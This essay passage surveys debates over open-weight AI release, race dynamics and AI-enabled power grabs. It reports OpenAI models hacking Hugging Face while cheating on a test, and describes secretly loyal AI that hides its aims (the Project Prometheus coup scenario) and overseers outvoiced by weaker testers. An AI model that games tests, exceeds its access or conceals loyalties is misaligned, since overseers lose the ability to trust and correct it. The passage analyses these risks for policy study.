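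Buterin calls his approach d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as air filters and secure software, and favouring those that don't need central control. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, thinks restriction backfires because governments normally exempt their armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He also thinks that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and gives as one example the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 is airborne.

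Buterin is almost as critical of people who would decentralise AI without doing anything about defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either repeated catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then keeps power. Open release could then concentrate power just as restriction could, but through disorder. He therefore accepts some limits. He would first make users liable for harm, with developers and the companies that run models for others sharing the liability. If that proved too weak, he would fit industrial AI chips with a lock that needs weekly approval from three international bodies. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, and armies would not be exempt. He regards these measures as a way to gain time, since he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can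 do today.

Later, in his essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin proposed forcing openness on companies that keep their systems closed, which U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* calls "mandatory diffusion". This goes further than the 2026 letter, whose signatories want to be allowed to publish weights but not required to.

### Measuring what a release adds

Howard and Buterin explain why restricting access has drawbacks, but not how much danger a particular release adds. Kapoor and colleagues devised a six-step method for working this out. They start from the premise that showing an open model can do something harmful proves little, since a model that accurately describes a dangerous virus may be doing no more than an encyclopedia could.

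The table applies their steps to spear phishing, in which a scammer sends emails tailored to each victim. It draws partly on their review of a 2023 study by Julian Hazell, who warned that language models would make these scams easier to run on a large scale.

| Step | Question | Machine-written scam emails |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | A low-skilled swindler plans the fraud and leaves the writing to a model. |
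| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models? | Swindlers already write such emails by hand. An analyst needs to know how many people they cheat, and of how much. |
| Existing defences | What already stops it? | Email services and operating systems block or flag many suspicious messages, whoever wrote them. |
| Marginal risk | What does the open model add to all this? | It adds risk if it gets more messages past the defences, or cheats more people, than other tools do. |
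| Ease of new defences | How readily could people respond? | Email companies can use AI to improve their filters. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Filters might stop working, or writing might never have been the hard part. |

How much harm an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. As an invented example, suppose a swindler working by hand sends 10,000 emails. Filters let through 1% of them, and one in a hundred recipients pays, so he cheats one person. With an open model he sends 100,000 emails and cheats ten people. With a closed chatbot that refuses a tenth of his requests, he sends 90,000 and cheats nine. The open model therefore adds nine victims compared with working by hand, but only one compared with the closed chatbot. If email companies then improve their filters so that half as many messages get through, he cheats five people with the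 open model.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of different dangers and found six of them incomplete. Hazell, for example, had described the threat clearly but had not examined how well existing protections would work against it. The exception, a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, measured how common such images already were and showed that most came from one family of open models. An incomplete study can't establish by itself that open models make things worse, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that its warning may still be true.

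The method doesn't always favour release. In their trial analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same ones. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could adapt an open image model to produce pictures of a particular woman, the model would run on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. Both judgements date from February 2024, and the one about software flaws in particular concerned much weaker models than those of 2026.

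Anyone who wants a model withheld must therefore name a plausible attacker, measure the harm that already occurs, show that present defences would fail, and compare the model fairly with search engines and with closed models whose safeguards people can get around. They must also consider how quickly defences could improve. These requirements are useful because they expose warnings that would apply equally well to a library. But they also favour release whenever evidence is missing, and the most direct evidence of misuse may appear only after publication, when nobody can take the weights back. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this method can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also can't settle a decision alone, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks.

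### A harmful use is not a bug

Open-source software has become secure partly because many people look for faults in it. When someone finds one, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it. The letter's signatories expect openness to make AI safer in much the same way.

The analogy with open-source software fails for deliberate misuse. A model that can write a persuasive letter for a charity can write one for a swindler, and this ability is not a flaw to be fixed. Even if a developer could train it away, the swindler would keep the old version. Software patches work because the person at risk is usually the one who installs them, but the victim of a scam has no access to the swindler's copy of the model.

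Supporters reasonably reply that the target can be patched. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it, and then no copy of the model can exploit that flaw. Howard applies the idea to biology. If desktop DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, he thinks securing them all would be a big job, but a much smaller one than policing all the world's computers. Patching works when the target's owner can repair it in time. It works less well for old hospital equipment that nobody maintains, and hardly at all for human bodies and trust. The software analogy does hold for real defects in a model, such as a hidden instruction that makes it insert weaknesses into code. Outsiders with the weights have a better chance of finding such a defect, and a company running its own copy of the model can replace that copy.

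### Many small steps

Another weakness of judging each release by its marginal risk is that risks can accumulate. Suppose 2% of untrained people could complete some dangerous task with the best tools now available, and a regulator allows any release that raises the figure by no more than four percentage points. If ten releases in a row each add four points, all ten are allowed and the figure reaches 42%. The regulator would have rejected a single release that added 40 points.

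The regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed starting point. If the limit were ten points above the original 2%, the first two releases would pass and the third would not. Supporters of openness can object that blocking the third model prevents only the four points it would have added, because the first two are already in circulation. That is true of a single decision, but a rule that applies to the whole series would prevent the remaining 32 points, though only if every capable developer, including those abroad, has to obey it.

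Supporters can also argue that small steps are safer than large ones. Ten modest releases give defenders nine chances to notice trouble and respond before the last one. The fifth step of Kapoor and colleagues' method takes improving defences into account. The argument for small steps is strong if somebody is watching for trouble and defences improve between releases. But if the trouble becomes clear only at the sixth release, all six models are already public and cannot be withdrawn.

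When the baseline includes closed models, an open model may seem to add no risk because a closed one already gives the same dangerous help. If the closed model's developer then fixes its safeguards, the open model becomes the main source of that help. An open model can also become more dangerous after release as people modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of why a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm may follow, and recommends explicit triggers for evaluating a model again.

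### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

One compromise is to let open models lag behind the best closed ones. People would first use a new capability through a service that its developer can correct or shut down. By the time an open model matched it, researchers would understand the risks better and defenders would have had some time to prepare. Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), thought that American companies were already settling on this arrangement. OpenAI had released its open gpt-oss models two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta was suggesting that it might keep its most capable future models closed.

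Brooks concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, but he opposes holding open models back. He argues that if the best AI becomes essential to ordinary work, keeping open models permanently behind would leave businesses and public agencies renting it from a few companies on whatever terms those companies set, which he calls "digital feudalism". Developers had already shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, and he thinks people who know a field are better placed than a distant AI company to fit a model to it. He also thinks safeguards inside the model get too much attention, since banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control dangerous materials.

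Above all, Brooks wants strong evidence before any restriction. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Less than a year later, Forlini reports, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. These were not open models, and nobody had asked them to hack anything, but the incident makes it hard to keep calling the advantage for hackers negligible.

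Under the compromise, a model that stays a year behind the frontier still reaches every capability a year later, so the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. And no American company or regulator can maintain that delay alone, as Kimi K3 showed. Brooks would instead permit open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. If necessary, he would also require frontier developers to obtain an independent evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and explain their decision in writing. This is close to the testing Amodei wants, but they differ on what should happen when the results are unclear. Brooks would normally let the developer release the model, while Amodei puts more weight on the fact that the developer could never take it back.

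## The case that whoever has powerful AI first is the greater danger

Amodei and Brooks disagree about when the public should get a capable model. Other writers worry more about the period before that, when only a company, a government or a few people inside one can use it. During that period, others have no model that can match it, whereas a swindler with a good chatbot faces banks and police who have good models too.

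Whoever has powerful AI first may have a narrow goal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) write in *AI-Enabled Coups* that someone might seize control of a country out of personal ambition, ideology or a sincere belief that leaving power to others would end in catastrophe. They don't say how many people have such motives, and they think most would at first want much less than a whole country.

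### From a head start to a decisive advantage

First-mover advantage is the gain from having a capability before others do. It usually disappears once competitors get the same capability. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals and keep them from ever catching up.

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to KatjaGrace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he meant enough of an advantage, in technology and otherwise, to dominate the world completely. Whoever held it could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single body that makes decisions for the whole world and can solve all its major cooperation problems.

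A country can have an overwhelming advantage and decline to use it. Early in the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale recounts that some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. President Eisenhower refused because of the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The essay therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder is able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. By this definition, a plague that would kill 99% of humanity gives no decisive advantage to a democracy, though it might to a terrorist group.

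The value of a head start depends on how fast the technology is improving. In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI's abilities double every year, a developer three months ahead has a model about 19% better than its rival's. If they double every month, the model is eight times better, and if they double every week, about 8,000 times better. Early writers often imagined AI going from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. pimpale expects this to take months or years with today's language models, because they take so long to train, and thinks several projects might then be improving rapidly at once with none far ahead.

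### How a lead could become power

AI that can do AI research would speed up AI progress, because each improved model could help build the next. Davidson and colleagues think the first developer to reach this point might quickly leave its competitors behind. To show how large its workforce could be, they cite an estimate that the biggest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each working day and night. Even 1 million would exceed the research staff of any company.

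AI labour could also replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. Buterin worried about soldiers who can no longer refuse to fire, and Davidson and colleagues extend this concern to office workers. A president who wants to use tax inspectors against his opponents needs enough inspectors who are willing to do it. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused for lack of staff, so cheap AI officials would let a leader enforce old laws selectively against his critics. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might care less about its citizens' prosperity, as some governments with large oil revenues do.

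Whoever leads in AI could be better than everyone else at hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy. Davidson and colleagues think a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everybody had these abilities, because different groups could keep each other in check.

### Three sources of risk for coups

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues say this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade some of them to take part. The worry is that AI could remove this requirement. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant skills, which was well beyond any existing system in April 2025.

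An army could deploy robots that obey one person. Davidson and colleagues call this singular loyalty. It could happen without deception, because a president is often the formal head of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow his orders. Engineers may also find it hard to specify when a machine should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the president and the supreme court might give an AI officer opposite accounts of the law.

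Secret loyalty is harder to notice. A secretly loyal AI would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else, as a human spy does. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, but these early examples are basic, easy to discover and technically difficult to train. Davidson and colleagues expect the most likely culprit to be an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could order that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal without any employee knowing.

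The few people with exclusive access to a powerful AI can use abilities nobody else has. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they are likely to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public for longer. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted, unmonitored version, arguing that it would make him more productive. If AI replaces the company's researchers, few other employees would need access.

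Davidson and colleagues combine all three in a fictional scenario set in 2030:

1. The US government merges all frontier AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. No independent developer is left to check his work.
2. The project builds an AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, which also removes the people who might have objected or told a journalist.
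3. Reeves becomes afraid that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
4. His AI workforce builds this loyalty into new models, and each generation passes it on to the next. Outside testers find nothing, because their own AI is much weaker than the project's.
5. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these models.
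6. The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, generals find that they can't countermand him, and he declares himself head of state.

Reeves begins with a fear that many people would share, and he needs no human accomplice after the second step. But his plan fails if any step fails. If, purely for illustration, each of the last five steps had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would succeed about 3% of the time. Davidson and colleagues describe other routes that avoid some of these steps. In one, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking models takes over robots that the army had secured properly. In another, which needs no robots, a head of state uses AI for propaganda and lawsuits against opponents, blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he ordered himself, and dissolves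 the legislature under emergency powers.

### Sharing dangerous abilities without publishing them

Davidson and colleagues propose different safeguards for different routes.

| Route to a coup | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| One person commands the military AI | Several officers must approve large orders, and courts may veto them. |
| Military AI is secretly loyal | The armed forces use AI from several independent developers. Auditors examine each model's weights, training data and code. Autonomous weapons have a separate off-switch that people control. |
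| Someone hacks military AI | Defenders get the best hacking models first and use them to repair critical systems. |
| Someone secretly builds an army | Several government bodies oversee weapons research, and also any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons. |
| A leader dismantles democracy from within | Rules forbid the use of government AI for party advantage. Many people get access to AI that is good at political strategy. |

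They would make most AI abilities public, including strategic planning where possible, but they don't want everyone to have a model that can design weapons. They want officials from several branches of government to watch each other's use of such a model. Someone can therefore fear concentration more than misuse and still oppose publishing the weights of every model. They consider access for a single person or group the most dangerous arrangement, so on their view, a policy that takes a model away from the public and leaves it with one agency would increase the danger.

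Someone powerful enough to attempt a coup might remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but note that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect many potential usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. This is plausible for someone like Reeves, who drifts into his plan, but less so for a determined autocrat.

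Writing rules for military AI is also difficult. If engineers trained it to accept a committee's reading of the law, the committee could stage a coup itself. If they let the AI interpret the law alone, someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Davidson and colleagues have no complete answer, but recommend testing models on as many strange cases as possible before any army relies on them.

### When developers race to be first

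If being first brings so much power, everyone has a reason to hurry, and the winner may cause a disaster without wanting to dominate anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

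Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, that µ is 2 and e is 1, and that both know the leader's capability is 1.6 and its rival's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.1. The rival could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, which would give it almost a 10% chance of building a working AI. It prefers that chance to certain defeat. To keep the rival out, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, which is the gap between their capabilities divided by e. It then wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8 and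 the chance of disaster would be only 20%, because the rival would rather let a careful competitor win than take such a gamble.

The leader's gap varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible capabilities. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
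| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row is the easiest to derive. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds d to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Two teams therefore take every precaution, while five each choose a safety level of 0.4. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI dangerous.

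Knowledge raises the risk because a team has more reason to gamble when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk, though. If skill matters much more (µ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

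Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about Project Prometheus because a single project with no competitors to race against would also have none to check it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a merger could allow more investment in safety and better protection against theft, but they would still avoid one unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. They also want developers to disclose what their models can do, while in the race model it is usually safer if competitors don't know. Developers could reduce this conflict by telling auditors and legislators more than they tell each other.

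### RAND's two-country model

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon ask why countries would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a question they think Armstrong and colleagues left unanswered. The three, who work at the American research organisation RAND, define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They call their model neutral because it covers both the case where the benefits of being first exceed the risks and the case where they don’t.

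Two identical countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Whenever at least one accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c.

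With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a small and a large loss from danger.

| Choices | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, when they would each get 60 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but should accelerate if its rival does. So both governments need to be convinced that AGI is dangerous, and each also needs a way to verify what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues compare this to nuclear arms control.

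They also consider countries that keep investing over many rounds without knowing when AGI will arrive. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. In their simplest version, with c = 10 and the other values above, both countries stay careful if each earns at least 10 × (1 − p)/p more per round from caution than it would from accelerating alone. This threshold is about 1.1 when p is 90% and 10 when p is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI seems closer, which is when it would be most useful.

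Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications, including that real countries may disagree about the risks and that the second country might profit from the first one's work. Another simplification, which matters more when AI is used for narrow goals, is that the model treats a country as a single player, so A is a gain to the whole nation. If a president or a company kept the gain and used it against the other citizens, most people in the winning country might have been better off if it had lost.

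### Changes to Grok's political answers

In one documented case, people inside a company altered a widely used model's political output. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers users of his social network, X. Its answers depend partly on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company can rewrite quickly and at little expense.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said someone had got around its review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). xAI didn't say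 what happened to the staff involved (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*), and their motive remains unknown.

The changes that summer were official. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. xAI then instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased (Fortune (2025)). When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WUSF (2025)). The programmer Simon Willison also found that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

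To measure the effect, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political survey questions under the different prompts xAI had used. By 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political*. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant.

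Musk's promises show that he wanted particular answers changed. He presented this as correcting a bias, and the evidence here doesn't establish that he was trying to win an election. He presumably didn't welcome all the results. Grok praised Hitler after xAI instructed it to be "politically incorrect", and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

Intent is harder to establish when a company changes the model itself. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two Grok releases on questions about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI planned the change. A political lean doesn't prove a plan either. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study of almost 500 American election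 contests in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% and an OpenAI model leaned the other way. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so much of its lean may have come from the sources it found.

The May incident shows that a major developer's internal controls could fail to stop its own staff, and the July changes show that little prevented the owner's opinions from shaping the answers other people received. These events were still very far from a coup. Grok controlled no armed forces, users noticed the changes, xAI reversed several of them, and anyone who disliked the answers could use another chatbot. The secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear would be part of the weights, so publishing the prompts would not reveal it.

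### Would anyone get far enough ahead?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubts that a small group could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a contribution to KatjaGrace's post, he argues that new technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves, and that a small team with better tools would still have to outpace everyone else's combined research. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to do this, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

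Bostrom replies that AI might produce such an abrupt jump. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could extend a temporary lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. They also expected rising costs to reduce the number of frontier developers. In July 2026, Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models, which counts against that expectation, at least for models the public can use. It is weaker evidence about the models developers keep to themselves, and how long developers' leads last is an empirical question.

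Physical limits could slow a leader even if rivals didn't. A new weapon requires experiments, materials and electricity as well as designs, and it may fail when an army first tries to use it. A country under attack might still launch nuclear missiles. pimpale therefore holds that a decisive advantage has to include a way to prevent or survive retaliation. Rivals who believed a country was close to such an advantage might bomb or hack its data centres first.

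These are strong objections to world domination, but weaker ones to a coup, which requires control of only one country. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening, and a country's nuclear missiles are of little use against someone who has seized its capital. Physical limits do matter a great deal in one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a company secretly builds its own army of drones, because the company would first need factories and robots on a huge scale. Christiano thinks a government would be more likely to confiscate such a company's assets than to lose a fight with it. In the scenario, the government moves against the company only after it has built all this, so officials would have to overlook a very large buildup.

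Armies and courts are still a serious obstacle to a seizure of power as long as they consist of people. A judge can declare it illegal, and soldiers can decide whom to obey. Davidson and colleagues agree, but they argue that military competition will push governments to replace soldiers with machines, that a war may make them do it hastily, and that a coup would need only part of the force to be automated. An outsider would have to wait for that and then take control of the machines, whereas a head of state already commands the army and the police, and could use AI officials, propaganda and selective prosecution before machines replaced any soldiers. Limiting the strongest models to governments would do nothing to prevent this.

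## The case for strengthening defences instead of limiting tools

The first three views differ over who should have the strongest models. People who hold the fourth think almost everyone will have the same abilities before long, whatever governments decide. They would put most effort into defending the places where harm happens, such as banks that send victims' savings to swindlers, companies that make DNA to order, and hospitals running old software. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them blocks good uses along with bad ones, and becomes harder as more developers build advanced AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) likewise holds that export controls can't keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy".

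### Why limits on a fixed ability wear out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent the spread of models that could enable such attacks.

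Toner's reason is that although training a frontier model gets more expensive every year, matching a given level of ability gets cheaper once a model has reached it. Suppose a model that can help a novice hack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and that this cost falls tenfold every two years (both figures are invented). Training an equally capable model would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six, which a criminal gang could afford. She notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

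She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had developed in the same way, needing less and less uranium until the traces in a large plot of land were enough to build one. Inspectors would have had to watch every landowner, and would still have missed some. She expects enforcement of a permanent ban on dangerous AI abilities to become just as intrusive and incomplete.

This objection does not apply to limits on the frontier itself. Toner thinks chip controls could realistically reduce the number of countries and companies able to build the largest computing clusters. Her argument is therefore no reason to worry less about a single company or government getting far ahead. She also doubts that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience with that problem.

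### The adaptation buffer

Toner would focus on what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in October, defenders have nine months. They would have 15 months if testers had foreseen the skill the previous July, and 21 if developers also delayed the open-weight model by six months. Toner supports both better forecasting and modest delays of this kind, so she is closer to Amodei than her essay's title suggests.

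Toner's own example dates from early 2025, when OpenAI had reported that the models behind Deep Research, its tool for writing researched reports, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun. She suggested using it to tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and prepare factories to produce vaccines quickly. She is not a biosecurity expert and offered the list as a sketch. More than a year later, other supporters of this approach were still asking for better DNA screening, which suggests governments had not made full use of the time.

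A better model doesn't protect a water company until the company has the money and staff to use it. This weakens the argument some people make that the buffer needs no deliberate effort, because defenders with this year's model can always beat attackers with last year's. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases.

### Normal technology and the missing quadrant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give similar advice based on a different forecast. In their April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. They thought AI was following a similar path. A survey in August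 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model can't be the main protection against misuse, because the model usually lacks the context needed to recognise a harmful request. A swindler might ask for a summary of someone's public posts and then, separately, for a friendly email about a conference. Neither request is suspicious, and only the swindler's own software connects them. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work later, when the fraud is easier to recognise. The point applies even more strongly to lawful uses such as mass tax appeals. Nothing in a single valid appeal shows that a company is sending thousands, but the tribunal receiving them can see how many there are.

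Narayanan and Kapoor call their general approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Some of the measures they list should help however AI develops, including early warning systems, technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. Others, such as encouraging competition through open models, would help against people who misuse AI but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. They worry most about people using AI for their own ends, and think the most common form will be business practices that enrich some at the expense of others, rather than terrorism. To counter this, they would prevent power from concentrating, which often means making capable AI more widely available.

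They also object that restriction relies on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that has neglected its other defences is suddenly exposed.

In November 2026, when AI was far more capable, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their chart has one axis for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and another for how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI company chiefs, and some of their strongest critics, score high only on the first, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. People who want to fit AI around existing professions and rules score high only on the second. The three place themselves in the missing quadrant, which is high on both. They call AI transformative and expect capable models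 to stay widely available, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks, though they had a reason to stress the neglect, because they were announcing a research organisation to work on such questions.

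Slow adoption is less reassuring when the user is an attacker. A hospital must find a budget, test a new security tool and train its staff, whereas a hacker working alone can use a new model on the day it comes out. If the pace of AI's effects depends on how fast institutions adopt it, so does the pace of defence, which is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on defenders being quick.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology and concluded that its dangers justify unusually strong government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that for years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws faster than any human. They say these tools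 ended up mainly helping defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than an intruder does. They concede that attackers needn't wait for slow organisations, and that the early years of the internet were rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

Supporters of strengthening defences also point out that restrictions can weaken defence. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, on the grounds that encryption would help criminals. It later relented, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

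### Which tools violent groups choose

Research on terrorism offers another reason to improve familiar defences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), written by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that most terrorist groups are cautious about technology. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

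Such groups do adopt tools that others have already made cheap and reliable. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to expire. The September 11 hijackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make existing work more efficient, especially translating propaganda, researching targets and raising money by fraud. They mention a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi who reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket. If the attacks stay much the same, controls on explosives and ordinary police work should still stop many of them.

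Adam Hadley, executive director of the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, agrees that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but argues that an open-weight model without safeguards fits this description almost perfectly. Its user needs no account, nobody logs the conversation, and no company can cut off access. In a pilot test his organisation ran, two such models complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

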